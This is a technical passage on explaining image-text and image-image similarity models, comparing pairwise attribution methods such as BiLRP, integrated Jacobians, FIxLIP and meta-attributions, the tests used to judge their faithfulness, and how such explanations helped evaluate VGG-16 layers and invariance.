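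### Reducing 25,425 pairs

The 196 patches and 30 tokens form 25,425 pairs: 19,110 between two patches, 435 between two tokens and 5,880 between a patch and a token. FIxLIP has two ways to reduce this number.

One option is to start with a heatmap that takes little compute, keep the 72 parts with the largest absolute values (about 62 patches and 10 tokens), and fit only the 2,556 pairs among them. This can discard important parts, because the filter drops any patch whose matches and clashes cancel in the heatmap. Adding a few low-ranked parts back and repeating the fit would help check for this.

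The other option is to fit only the 5,880 patch-token pairs. Because each part is hidden independently, leaving out the pairs within the image and within the text doesn't change the best-fitting patch-token values, as long as the formula keeps its single-part effects. It only moves the omitted effects into the constant and the single-part effects. This is only approximately true when the number of masks is limited.

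### InteractionLIME

Boris Joukovsky and colleagues had already explained CLIP by masking in 2023, with a method called InteractionLIME. It extends LIME, a popular technique that explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the scores of altered copies of the input. InteractionLIME fits

$$\varphi(z, z') = z^{\top} W z' + c$$

where $z$ and $z'$ contain a 1 for each visible patch or token and a 0 for each hidden one. The matrix $W$ is the pair matrix.

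This formula has a constant but no single-part effects, so in the example with one patch and one word, it must use the same value $c$ for the scores 0.05, 0.10 and 0.12. If all four masks are weighted equally, the best choice is the average of these scores, 0.09, which leaves $0.30 - 0.09 = 0.21$ for the pair. This is higher than the true interaction of 0.13 because it includes some of the separate effects of the patch and the word.

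Moeller and colleagues found no public code for InteractionLIME and wrote their own version to compare with integrated Jacobians. They removed parts of one input in order of attributed importance and measured the area under the curve of the falling similarity score, where a smaller area means a better ranking. The results for OpenAI's CLIP were:

| Parts removed | InteractionLIME | Integrated Jacobians | Random order |
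|---|---|---|---|
| Text tokens | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| Image patches | 20.25 | 16.33 | 20.47 |

InteractionLIME ranked words about as well as integrated Jacobians but ranked patches barely better than chance. It also located objects poorly. On photographs from COCO, a standard collection of captioned images, the patch it linked most strongly to an object's name was inside that object's bounding box in 34.9% of cases, compared with 79.0% for integrated Jacobians.

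The large number of patches is a likely reason. Each patch changes the score only slightly, and InteractionLIME has to estimate thousands of weights from a limited set of masks. It also needs tuning, so a different implementation might perform better.

### Deriving interactions from heatmaps

Masking can also be combined with an existing heatmap method. In 2026, Baniecki and colleagues proposed meta-attributions, which measure how hiding one part changes the heatmap value of another. To explain the value of part $i$, the method keeps that part visible, hides subsets of the others, and recomputes the heatmap each time. The Shapley value of part $j$ in this procedure is its influence on part $i$, written $R_{j \to i}$. Together with $R_{i \to i}$, the value that part $i$ gets when everything else is hidden, the influences add up to the original heatmap value:

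$$R_i = R_{i \to i} + \sum_{j \neq i} R_{j \to i}$$

With Shapley values as the heatmap method, the patch from the earlier example has a value of 0.05 when the word is hidden and 0.115 when it is visible, so the word's influence on the patch is 0.065. The patch's influence on the word is also 0.065, and the two influences sum to the interaction of 0.13.

With other heatmap methods the two directions can differ. Baniecki and colleagues illustrate this with the function $f(x) = x_1 + x_1 x_2^2$. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, the output is 5, of which 1 comes from $x_1$ alone and 4 from the interaction. With a reference of zero, their formulas give:

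| Method | $x_1$ alone | $x_2$ alone | $x_2$ on $x_1$ | $x_1$ on $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.44 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 5 |
| Meta-attribution of Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Meta-attribution of integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 5 |
| Meta-attribution of Gradient × Input | 1 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 13 |

Integrated Hessians gives $x_2$ an effect of its own, although $x_2$ doesn't affect the output when $x_1$ is zero. Meta-attributions avoid this error. But the function is the same in every row, so the difference between the two directions comes from the heatmap method. It shouldn't be read as a direction of influence inside the model. The last row also shows that meta-attributions add up to the output only if the original heatmap does.

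For CLIP, the method can hide words in the caption and recompute Grad-ECLIP's heatmap over the intact image each time. This gives a table of each word's influence on each patch. The exact calculation takes $2^d$ captions for $d$ words, so 10 words need 1,024 captions. Baniecki and colleagues recommend sampling the captions instead when there are about 20 words or more.

A test of the method used grids of four photographs and measured the share of attribution that linked each object's name to the right photograph. Random attributions would score 0.25. With all four objects named, converting to meta-attributions raised Grad-ECLIP's score on CLIP from 0.25 to 0.84 and an attention-based heatmap's score from 0.25 to 0.90. Integrated Jacobians scored 0.86. On the much larger MetaCLIP-2, the attention-based meta-attributions and integrated Jacobians both scored 0.86.

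The improvement shows that the conversion recovers the word-to-region links that a heatmap lacks, but those links may not reflect what the encoder computed. Changing how the method hid words shifted the scores by at most 0.05.

Meta-attributions also inherit the faults of the heatmaps they start from. MaskCLIP, one of the heatmap methods in the study, gave uninterpretable results on MetaCLIP-2, and Baniecki and colleagues left that combination out.

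The same procedure can measure how two words jointly affect an image patch. In a photograph of two dogs, the word piece "york" was linked to both animals, but "york" and "shire" together were linked only to the Yorkshire terrier. Because this effect involves three parts, a matrix of pairwise interactions cannot represent it.

### Effects within one input

FIxLIP reports interactions between two patches or two words, as well as the effects of single parts. BiLRP and integrated Jacobians report only pairs that take one part from each input. Patches do interact inside the encoder, but these two methods include the effects of those interactions in the cross-input cells, where a reader can't tell them apart from independent matches.

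Suppose two patches each show half of a dog, and the caption is "dog". Encoder A recognises the dog only when both halves are visible, so its score is $x_1 x_2 t$, where $t$ stands for the word. Encoder B gives half a point for each half, so its score is $\tfrac12(x_1 + x_2)t$. With every value at 1 and every reference at 0, both scores are 1. Integrated Jacobians gives both encoders the same pair matrix, but FIxLIP at $p = 0.5$ doesn't:

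| | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians: each half with "dog" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| FIxLIP: each half with "dog" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| FIxLIP: the two halves with each other | 0.5 | 0 |
| FIxLIP: each part alone | −0.25 | 0 |
| FIxLIP: constant | 0.125 | 0 |

The link between the two halves shows that encoder A needs both. However, FIxLIP also gives each part a negative effect, although no part has any effect alone. The formula has no term for interactions among three parts, so the fit compensates with the other terms. The coefficients for encoder A sum to 0.875 instead of 1.

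A negative interaction can mean either redundancy or conflict. If two patches each raise the score from 0 to 1 on their own, and the score stays at 1 with both visible, their interaction is −1. The interaction is also −1 if one patch alone raises the score to 1, the other alone has no effect, and the score is 0 with both visible. A patch lowers the score only in the second case. The patches' individual effects distinguish the two cases, since they are 1 and 1 in the first and 1 and 0 in the second.

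An unmatched object lengthens the embedding, which lowers the cosine. Masking also captures this effect, but BiLRP's pair matrix leaves it out. For example, suppose the caption's embedding is (1, 0) and the image's is (1, 1), where the second entry comes from an object the caption doesn't mention. Hiding that object changes the image's embedding to (1, 0) and raises the cosine from 0.71 to 1.

BiLRP and integrated Jacobians are suited to showing how the score of two intact inputs divides among matches between them, such as a match between a word and an image region. They are less good at predicting what the score would be if some parts were missing. In the example with one patch and one word, the pair's value of 0.13 doesn't explain why the patch alone scores 0.10 and the word alone 0.12. Baniecki and colleagues think this is why integrated Jacobians did poorly in their test of ranking subsets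 of the input by similarity.

FIxLIP is the better choice for predicting the effect of removing something, or for finding a small set of patches and words that keeps the score high. Its single-part effects are harder to interpret as matches. A patch's own effect is the change in score it causes when the caption is fully masked, and a fully masked caption still has an embedding. A large effect may only mean that the patch is similar to the encoder's embedding of an empty text.

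## Testing whether a pairwise explanation is faithful

BiLRP, integrated Jacobians and FIxLIP can produce three different pair matrices for the same two inputs, and for a real encoder nobody knows the correct one. Researchers therefore test for properties that a faithful explanation should have. For example, removing a patch that the explanation marks as important should change the similarity score. Each test covers only part of faithfulness, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

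### Conservation

The quickest test is to add up the pair matrix and compare the total with the model's output. In an example from Opitz and colleagues, two sentences have a similarity of 0.618, and integrated Jacobians with 50 steps give an error of 0.001. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) applies the same check to a bird classifier, dividing its output among the parts of one image and pairs of those parts. The largest error over 5,794 test images was 0.000015, which is no more than rounding error.

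A large gap between the matrix's sum and the similarity score usually has an identifiable cause, such as relevance lost to biases, a reference input that isn't neutral, or too few integration steps. A small gap is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful, because the sum doesn't depend on how the matrix divides the score. For example, spreading a score of 0.588 evenly over 5,880 patch-token pairs gives each pair 0.0001. The resulting matrix has exactly the right sum but contains no information about what the encoder matched.

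### Weight randomisation

An explanation should depend on what the encoder has learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes two tests for this. The first replaces the model's weights with random values, and the second retrains the model on shuffled labels. The explanation should change in both cases. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two older heatmap methods, failed the first test. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative.

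Some variants of LRP come close to failing the randomisation test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tests SplitLRP on VGG-16 and finds a rank correlation of about 1.00 between the heatmaps before and after randomisation. The paper attributes this to the variant's non-negative weight matrices, which make the propagated values explode. BiLRP with a large $\gamma$ also relies mainly on positive weights, so this test is worth running before trusting such settings.

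Meijer and Bos (2025), in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, ran the test on a similarity explanation. Their method applies random masks to one image to find the regions that bring it closer to a fixed second input or push it further away. They compared a photograph of a bee with one of a fly and randomised VGG-16 one layer at a time. The correlation between the new and original heatmaps fell to 0.09 after one layer when they started from the output, and to 0.30 when they started from the input. It never rose above 0.30 as they randomised more layers.

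Randomising a single layer and leaving the others intact gave a correlation as high as 0.92. The layer may have had little effect on the embedding, so this isn't necessarily a fault in the explanation. Recording how much the similarity score changed would help to check this. The test also covered only one pair of images and produced heatmaps rather than pair matrices.

*Keeping Parts Honest* includes pairs of parts, although both parts in a pair come from the same image. Randomising the classifier's final stage cut its accuracy on birds from 92.0% to 1.5%. The rank correlation between the old and new contributions of parts and pairs fell from 1 to 0.

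Siamese encoders complicate the test because both inputs go through the same random weights. If a linear encoder $\phi(x) = Wx$ has a large random $W$, the columns of $W$ are nearly orthogonal, so $\langle W_i, W_{i'} \rangle$ is close to zero unless $i = i'$. The correct pair matrix therefore links each feature to itself, just as it does for an encoder that leaves its input unchanged. A random text encoder may likewise match identical words, in which case an explanation that still links them is correct. Testing on inputs with few identical parts can avoid this problem, as can giving the two copies of the encoder different random weights.

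Masking methods also produce different explanations from run to run. Meijer and Bos found an average standard deviation between runs of about 0.14 per pixel with 100 masks, compared with 0.03 with 2,000 masks. A low correlation after randomising the encoder is little evidence of faithfulness if two runs on the original encoder also correlate poorly.

### Models with a known answer

One way to test a pairwise explanation is to train a network on a task where the matches are known, then compare the explanation with the correct pair matrix. Eberle and colleagues wrote a simple model that counts the matching digits in two six-digit sequences, then trained a neural network to reproduce its counts. They represented each digit as a vector of ten non-negative numbers and made the vectors correlated so that the task wouldn't be too easy. The network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and an embedding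 of 50 numbers. After 10,000 training steps, its error had fallen to 0.001.

They summed each explanation into a 6 by 6 matrix, with one row or column per digit, and measured its cosine with the correct matrix. They compared four methods:

| Method | Value of each cell | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | $(x_i x'_{i'})^2$ | Doesn't separate matching digits from others |
| Curvature | $\left(\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i \partial x'_{i'}}\right)^2$ | No better than saliency |
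| Hessian × Product | $x_i x'_{i'}\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i \partial x'_{i'}}$ | Much closer, with some false negative links |
| BiLRP | Propagation with $\gamma = 0.09$ | Closest, with far fewer negative links |

Saliency fails because it uses only the inputs and ignores the network's output. The best $\gamma$ was small but not zero. Eberle and colleagues used values up to 0.5 for photographs, so a setting that works on this benchmark may not work on another network.

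Vasileiou and Eberle built a similar test for text. They fine-tuned BERT to predict how many nouns and proper nouns two sentences have in common. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true counts on new sentences. The correct matrix links each shared noun to its copy, and the average cosine with that matrix was:

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| BiLRP | 0.81 |
| Dot products of token embeddings | 0.67 |
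| Hessian × Product | 0.62 |

The token embeddings mostly linked identical words, whether or not they were nouns. Hessian × Product was more selective, but it performed worse than this simple baseline because it produced many negative links. All three methods performed worse when the sentences shared many nouns.

These cosines need a baseline because even an uninformative matrix scores above zero. If six of the 36 digit pairs match, a matrix with the same value in every cell gets a cosine of 0.41. The cosine also ignores scale, so doubling every value in a correct matrix doesn't change its cosine, even though the matrix then sums to twice the similarity score.

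A more serious weakness is that a network can give the right answer without computing it in the expected way. Suppose a network compares single digits by starting from a constant 0.1, then adding 0.9 for a match or subtracting 0.1 for a mismatch. It correctly outputs 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. A faithful explanation would show −0.1 for a mismatch, but the benchmark would count that as an error. Some of the negative links that BiLRP removes may therefore be real.

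The noun-counting model doesn't perform its task perfectly either. Its mean squared error on new sentences was 0.87, a typical error of almost one noun, so part of the gap between 0.81 and 1 may come from the model rather than from BiLRP.

Neither benchmark included integrated Jacobians or a masking method. Users can run a small version of the test on their own encoder by pasting the same distinctive symbol into two unrelated photographs. If the similarity score rises, the cells linking the two symbols should account for most of the rise.

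### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test used to compare InteractionLIME with integrated Jacobians removes the most important parts first, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the parts in the same order, so a larger area is better.

The conditional version of these tests changes one input and leaves the other intact. Moeller and colleagues used it on images and captions from COCO. Their comparison included ITSM, which multiplies each patch's vector by each token's vector without tracing anything back through the encoder. For a CLIP model trained on LAION, a public collection of web images and captions, and fine-tuned on COCO, the areas were:

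| Method | Deleting patches | Inserting patches | Deleting tokens | Inserting tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 65.94 | 113.35 | 4.32 | 9.26 |
| InteractionLIME | 83.43 | 86.48 | 4.05 | 9.89 |
| Interaction-CAM | 91.39 | 80.21 | 7.86 | 7.77 |
| ITSM, hidden layer | 88.88 | 87.53 | 7.41 | 6.72 |
| ITSM, output layer | 101.35 | 69.01 | 6.28 | 7.82 |
| Random order | 85.04 | 85.18 | 7.52 | 7.47 |

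Integrated Jacobians did best on images by a wide margin, but InteractionLIME did best on both text tests. Interaction-CAM and output-layer ITSM ranked the patches worse than a random order. On OpenAI's CLIP, integrated Jacobians and InteractionLIME scored nearly the same on token insertion, at 1.06 and 1.04. On patch insertion, integrated Jacobians scored 24.43, and no other method exceeded 20.60.

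These results support the row and column sums of the pair matrix rather than its individual cells. The conditional test on images ranks patches by the sum of each patch's links to the caption. Swapping the values for "dog" and "frisbee" at every patch would leave that ranking unchanged, so the test can't show whether the matrix links each word to the right region.

To test one link, a user can remove patch $i$ and token $j$ separately and then together:

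$$I_{ij} = y - y_{-i} - y_{-j} + y_{-i,-j}$$

Here $y$ is the original score and the subscripts show what is missing. Computing $I_{ij}$ for a dual encoder takes only two extra encodings, one of the edited image and one of the edited text. For a linear encoder without a constant term, $I_{ij}$ equals the cell in the pair matrix exactly. In a deep encoder, $I_{ij}$ and the cell can differ even when the link is real. For example, if two patches show the same dog, removing one may barely change the score, so it's better to remove both together.

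Vasileiou and Eberle tried another variant on real sentence pairs. They added the tokens of one sentence in order of summed relevance and measured how quickly its embedding approached that of the full sentence. BiLRP had the smallest area under the distance curve for every model and dataset. However, an embedding can move without changing the similarity. If the other sentence has the embedding (1, 0), moving from (1, 1) to (1, 0) covers a distance of 1 but leaves the dot product at 1.

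A correct ranking can also produce a flat curve. In their test with the bee and the fly, Meijer and Bos used the network's class probabilities as the embedding. Removing the most fly-like pixels of the bee changed the distance no more than removing random pixels. They explain that the network already gave the bee class a high probability, so removing a little evidence for a fly made almost no difference.

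### Predicting the scores of masked inputs

A more demanding test hides parts of both inputs and compares the actual score with the one the explanation predicts. The prediction is the sum of the values for all visible parts and visible pairs. Baniecki and colleagues call their version p-faithfulness correlation:

$$\mu_{\text{corr}} = \text{rank correlation of } \nu(M) \text{ and } \hat\nu(M) \text{ over random masks } M$$

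As in FIxLIP, $\nu(M)$ is the actual score with only the parts in $M$ visible, $\hat\nu(M)$ is the prediction, and each part is visible with probability $p$. The test uses ranks because many methods don't produce values on the same scale as the score.

Baniecki and colleagues used 1,000 masks for each of 1,000 image-caption pairs from COCO. At each $p$, FIxLIP fitted at that $p$ did better than the comparison methods, whose correlations were around 0.5. FIxLIP fitted at $p = 0.7$ predicted scores at $p = 0.3$ much better than FIxLIP fitted at $p = 0.3$ predicted scores at $p = 0.7$, which supports their preference for light masking.

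The comparison favours FIxLIP, since it chooses its coefficients to minimise the prediction error on exactly this kind of masked input. The test also doesn't isolate the pairs. The earlier example with one patch and one word shows this:

| Visible parts | Actual score | Heatmap's prediction | Prediction from the pair alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch only | 0.10 | 0.115 | 0 |
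| Word only | 0.12 | 0.135 | 0 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Rank correlation | | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The heatmap has a perfect correlation even though it contains no links, while the correct interaction of 0.13 has a correlation of only 0.77. A fairer way to test the links would be to fit one formula with pair terms and one without, then compare their predictions on new masks.

Baniecki and colleagues also extended insertion and deletion to both inputs at once. For each number of parts $k$, they use the explanation to choose the set $M_{\max,k}$ with the highest predicted score and the set $M_{\min,k}$ with the lowest. They then add up the differences between the actual scores:

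$$\mu_{\text{AID}} = \sum_k \left[\nu(M_{\max,k}) - \nu(M_{\min,k})\right]$$

A random choice scores 0 on average. Searching all possible sets would take too long, so each set is built greedily, adding one part at a time. FIxLIP found sets of patches and words whose removal raised the similarity, but the gradient methods did not. FIxLIP's advantage shrank as the number of patches grew.

Integrated Jacobians did poorly on this test because its matrix has no effects for single parts.

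### Localisation

Localisation tests compare an explanation with a person's idea of the right match. Point Game Accuracy is the share of cases in which the patch most strongly linked to an object's name lies inside the object's bounding box. Point Game Energy is the share of the positive attribution that falls inside the box. Suppose one patch inside the box has an attribution of 5 and two patches outside have 4 and 3. The case counts as accurate because the strongest patch is inside the box, but the energy is 5/12, or 0.42.

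Moeller and colleagues measured both on about 3,500 image-caption pairs from COCO. They included only objects that appeared once in the image and were larger than one patch. For OpenAI's CLIP, the results in per cent were:

| Method | Accuracy | Median energy |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 79.0 | 72.3 |
| Interaction-CAM | 54.6 | 38.6 |
| ITSM, hidden layer | 38.1 | 29.8 |
| InteractionLIME | 34.9 | 27.9 |
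| ITSM, output layer | 21.4 | 18.1 |

Large boxes make the test easier. If a box covers half the image, a random patch falls inside it half the time. Reporting the average box size with the results would show how much of the accuracy comes from chance.

The test with grids of four ImageNet photographs, which Baniecki and colleagues designed, shows more directly whether an explanation separates several matches. The text names between one and four of the objects. For each name, positive links to its own photograph and negative links to the other three count as correct. The metric is the share of the total absolute attribution that is correct. On a CLIP model with 49 patches, the averages over 500 inputs were:

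| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, $p = 0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Grad-ECLIP's decline is about what we would expect from any heatmap. If a caption names $n$ objects and the heatmap highlights all $n$ photographs equally, only $1/n$ of the attribution falls on the photograph of any one object. That gives 0.50, 0.33 and 0.25 for two, three and four objects, close to the measured values.

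Baniecki and colleagues give 0.25 as the chance level, but that applies only when all links are positive. With random signs, half the links to the right photograph and half the links to the wrong ones count as correct, which gives 0.50. FIxLIP and integrated Jacobians still score well above 0.50. The test used only ten object classes, and a grid of four unrelated photographs is unlike most pictures that people caption.

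### Why the tests disagree

Integrated Jacobians scored highest in the four-image game but poorly when Baniecki and colleagues masked both inputs. The four-image game uses only the links between words and patches, which are all the method computes. Predicting the score after masking both inputs also requires the effects of single parts and of pairs within one input. In the conditional tests, the other input stays intact, so the sum of a patch's links is a reasonable guide to the effect of removing it.

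The results therefore don't show that one method is best overall. The four-image game and the tests of individual links matter more for finding which region a word matched, while the masked-score tests matter more for finding a small set of patches and words that keeps the score high.

Localisation assumes that the encoder matched the right object, which is a particular weakness when looking for Clever Hans matches. In one of Baniecki and colleagues' examples, the strongest interaction linked the word "doll" to a patch with the printed word "dollar". Suppose the printed word contributed 0.20 to CLIP's score and an actual doll contributed 0.05. A faithful explanation would have an energy of 0.05/0.25 = 0.20 for the doll, while an explanation that put everything on the doll would get a perfect 1. Choosing methods by localisation alone therefore favours those that hide such errors.

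A low localisation score can come from the encoder as well as the explanation. With the same explanation method, fine-tuning the LAION model on COCO raised the accuracy from 63.3% to 83.2%. Moeller and colleagues also examined cases with an energy below 0.2, about 200 for each of three models. Roughly half showed scenes such as bathrooms, offices and sports grounds, where the same objects often appear together. They conclude that CLIP has trouble telling such objects apart. But the localisation score alone can't rule out an error in the explanation.

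### Unfamiliar inputs and realistic edits

Tests that remove parts of an input, like masking methods, give the model unfamiliar inputs. The score can change because the masked image is unlike the images the model was trained on, as well as because information was removed.

Meijer and Bos give an example in which the amount of masking changes the explanation. They compared a photograph of a car with the caption "a bicycle". The heatmap highlighted the wheels when the masks left at most 10% of the image visible, and the body of the car when they left between 20% and 90% visible. Meijer and Bos suggest that the model may treat wheels as parts of a bicycle when nothing else is visible.

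Realistic edits avoid most of this problem. Moeller and colleagues replaced one object in a caption with another plausible object that wasn't in the picture. The new caption should score lower, and so should the link between the replaced word and the original object's region. They used 100 hand-checked pairs from COCO and a larger set called HNC, for which a program generated the captions:

| | COCO | HNC |
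|---|---|---|
| Similarity score fell | 95.2% | 89.1% |
| Attribution to the object's region fell | 95.2% | 74.1% |

In at least 15% of cases on HNC, the score must have fallen while the attribution to the object's region did not. The explanation could be wrong in these cases, or the score might have fallen because of other words or regions, since changing one word can alter the vectors of its neighbours. Still, this test is harder to pass for the wrong reason than a deletion test, because both captions are ordinary sentences.

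Images are harder to edit. Painting over a logo with the surrounding texture usually looks more natural than blanking it out, but it can leave traces. Making the same edit to a nearby region without a logo gives an estimate of how much the editing itself changes the score.

### Impossibility results

An explanation that passes these tests may still not predict what happens when an input changes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for first-order methods that satisfy two conditions. The first is conservation relative to a reference. The second is that, when a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both.

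The theorem concerns a user who sees only the attributions and has to decide between two claims about the model near a given input, such as whether the score rises or falls as a feature increases. For sufficiently flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, no decision rule can guarantee better results than random guessing.

An attribution that satisfies conservation may not show how the output responds to a small change in a feature. Suppose two functions of a single feature have a reference of 0 and an input of 1. One is $f(x) = x$. The other rises from 0 to 1.2 at $x = 0.8$, then falls to 1 at $x = 1$. Both go from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input, so conservation requires an attribution of 1 for each. But increasing the feature slightly from 1 raises the first function's output and lowers the second's.

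The same problem affects pair matrices. Suppose one encoder is either function and the other returns its input of 1 unchanged. Integrated Jacobians then gives the single pair a value of 1 in both cases. More generally, for a fixed caption, the row sums of its matrix are the integrated gradients, with respect to the image, of the score with that caption minus the score with the reference caption, so the theorem applies to them directly.

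Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that a positive attribution doesn't imply that increasing a feature will increase the output, and that an attribution of zero doesn't imply that the output is insensitive to the feature. They cite a clinical-trial study that treated near-zero Shapley values as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured outcome. In a similarity model, a strong link between two logos doesn't prove that removing one would lower the score.

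The guarantee is for the worst case, because it has to hold for every model in a broad class. A trained encoder may do better, and the result doesn't apply to linear models. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in a theoretical analysis of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. A plain gradient can be more reliable for very small changes, because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves at a distant reference.

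Developers of pairwise methods have mostly accepted these limits. Moeller and colleagues cite the result and warn against drawing conclusions about what would happen if a feature changed. They say their attributions are not guaranteed to be faithful but still offer useful insight into how CLIP matches words and regions. Baniecki and colleagues also acknowledge the scepticism, but maintain that attribution remains crucial for analysing large vision models. Neither group disputes the theorem, and both in effect use attributions to find candidate matches, which other evidence then has to confirm.

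*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The argument relies on equally good models that depend on different features. If a logo and a background always appear together in the training data, one encoder may match images by the logo and another by the background. A pair matrix that is correct for one encoder may therefore fail to describe the other.

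Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. To find out whether a logo matters, for example, one can change the logo in many images and record the scores. This takes more work than reading a heatmap, but the computation is fairly manageable for similarity models because one can reuse the embeddings of unchanged inputs.

### A minimum set of checks

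For a conclusion about what an encoder matched, a reasonable minimum is:

1. **Compare the sum of the matrix with its target.** The target is the score for BiLRP and the four-term difference for integrated Jacobians. For FIxLIP, compare the prediction for the intact pair with its actual score. Report the gap along with the matrix.
2. **Recompute the matrix with different settings and with random weights.** Vary $\gamma$, the reference input or the masking probability, and repeat any random sampling. The important links should survive these changes but disappear when the weights are random, except for links between identical parts.
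3. **Plant a match.** Add the same unusual symbol or word to two unrelated inputs. If the score rises, the matrix should link the two additions.
4. **Edit both ends of every link that the conclusion depends on.** Change each part separately and then both together, using realistic replacements where possible. Make the same edits to parts of similar size that the matrix doesn't link.
5. **Repeat the edits on new inputs.** One pair can establish what happened in that comparison, but a claim about the encoder in general needs many pairs, chosen without looking at their explanations.

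## Comparing and validating image similarity models

Choosing between similarity models usually requires someone to label many pairs of images by how similar they are, which takes longer when only specialists can read the material. In 2020, Eberle and colleagues tried explaining a handful of pairs with BiLRP and using the links it found between the images in each pair to decide which model to trust. They worked mainly with VGG-16, which dates from the mid-2010s, so their findings about what it matches may not hold for newer encoders.

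Some of VGG-16's matches were sensible. In two photographs of birds, the eyes contributed to the high score, and in two photographs of aeroplanes, the front sections matched. Other matches were surprising, such as a horse's muzzle with a sheep's head. In another pair, the score came from a small white calf at the right of one picture, although a person would expect the two large animals to match.

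### Choosing a layer

An embedding can come from any layer of a network. Eberle and colleagues built five similarity models from VGG-16, one after each of its pooling layers (5, 10, 17, 24 and 31), to see which would transfer best to three new image collections. Two contained photographs of faces, Unconstrained Facial Images (UFI) and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). The third contained illustrations from the Sphaera corpus, a set of 358 scanned astronomy textbooks from the 15th to the 17th century.

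For each collection, Eberle and colleagues took one test image and its most similar training image, and compared the explanations at layers 17 and 31. The links at layer 31 concentrated on the eyes or nose of a face, or on a few lines of an illustration, while those at layer 17 covered much more of the picture. They suspected that the last layer had specialised in VGG-16's original task and lost features that the new tasks needed.

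To check, they trained a linear classifier, a support vector machine, on each layer's output. This kind of classifier scores a new image by a weighted sum of its dot products with training images, so it depends directly on the similarity model. The test accuracies were:

| Collection | Classes | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 17 | Layer 24 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFI faces | 605 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
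| LFW faces | 61 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Sphaera illustrations | 111 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The results for faces agree with the explanations. For illustrations, the links narrowed similarly, but accuracy fell by only 0.02. A narrow explanation was therefore a good reason to test the last layer, but it didn't predict how much accuracy would fall there. The preference for layer 17 over layers 10 and 24 also comes from the classifiers, since the published explanations cover only layers 17 and 31.

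Besides specialisation, a coarser spatial grid at layer 31 may explain some of the drop in accuracy. VGG-16 reduces the 64 by 64 pixel face images to a grid of 8 by 8 positions at layer 17 and 2 by 2 at layer 31. Repeating the test with larger images would help separate the two explanations.

### Testing invariance

A similarity model is invariant to a change, such as a rotation, if it gives a high score to two images that differ only by that change. A high score is not enough on its own, because a model that rated every pair as similar would pass. Eberle and colleagues therefore divide the average score of pairs that should match by the average score of all pairs:

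$$\mathrm{INV} = \frac{\langle y(x,x') \rangle_{\text{local}}}{\langle y(x,x') \rangle_{\text{global}}}$$

They computed this ratio on sports videos, in which people turn, move and change size from frame to frame. The local pairs were frames of the same video at most five steps apart, and the global pairs included frames from different videos. The ratio was 2.30 at layer 5, 2.31 at layer 10, 2.43 at layer 17, 2.87 at layer 24 and 4.00 at layer 31. From these numbers alone, the last layer seems the most robust to movement.

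BiLRP, however, showed that some of layer 31's similarity scores came partly from objects other than the athlete. In a clip of a diver, the links joined parts of the rotating body. In a clip of a footballer taking a corner kick, some links followed the player, but a sizeable part of the score came from the stationary corner flag in the background. In a golf clip, part of the score came from a small red object in the grass that a viewer could easily overlook.

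Stationary objects can inflate the ratio. If nearby frames score 8 on average and all pairs score 2, the ratio is 4. But if stationary objects contribute 3 of the 8 points, the 5 from moving objects give a ratio of only 2.5. Eberle and colleagues don't report this share, and they explain only layer 31, so we can't tell how much of the rise across layers came from stationary objects. The ratio can also rise because unrelated frames become less similar, even if the model gets no better at matching moving objects.

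They describe this as a Clever Hans effect in the measurement, because an observer who sees only the ratio credits the network with more invariance than it has. They suggest combining explanations with optical flow, which estimates where each pixel moves between two frames. A better measure could then count only links between a moving object's old and new positions.

The same problem appeared in the Sphaera illustrations. VGG-16 gave high scores to two pairs of drawings, each showing the same content in different orientations. The links mostly joined parts that the rotation left in place, at the centre of the drawings in one pair and at the border in the other. A drawing without such fixed parts might not match its rotated copy.

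Eberle and colleagues tried a simple repair. The new model flips and rotates both images in every combination and keeps the highest score:

$$y^{\text{new}}(x,x') = \max_{\tau,\tau'}\, y(\tau(x), \tau'(x'))$$

Here $\tau$ and $\tau'$ are the flips and rotations. With quarter turns and mirror images, each drawing has eight versions, so comparing a pair takes 16 encodings and 64 dot products. BiLRP then explains the combination with the highest dot product.

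After the change, the model matched some of the rotated content, including the letters "tic" in one pair. In the other pair, it still largely ignored the triangular shadow of a planet, part of the drawing's subject. Because the maximum can't be lower than the original score, unrelated drawings may also score as more similar. Testing the repair properly would require unrelated pairs as well as rotated copies.

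### The bigram network for historical tables

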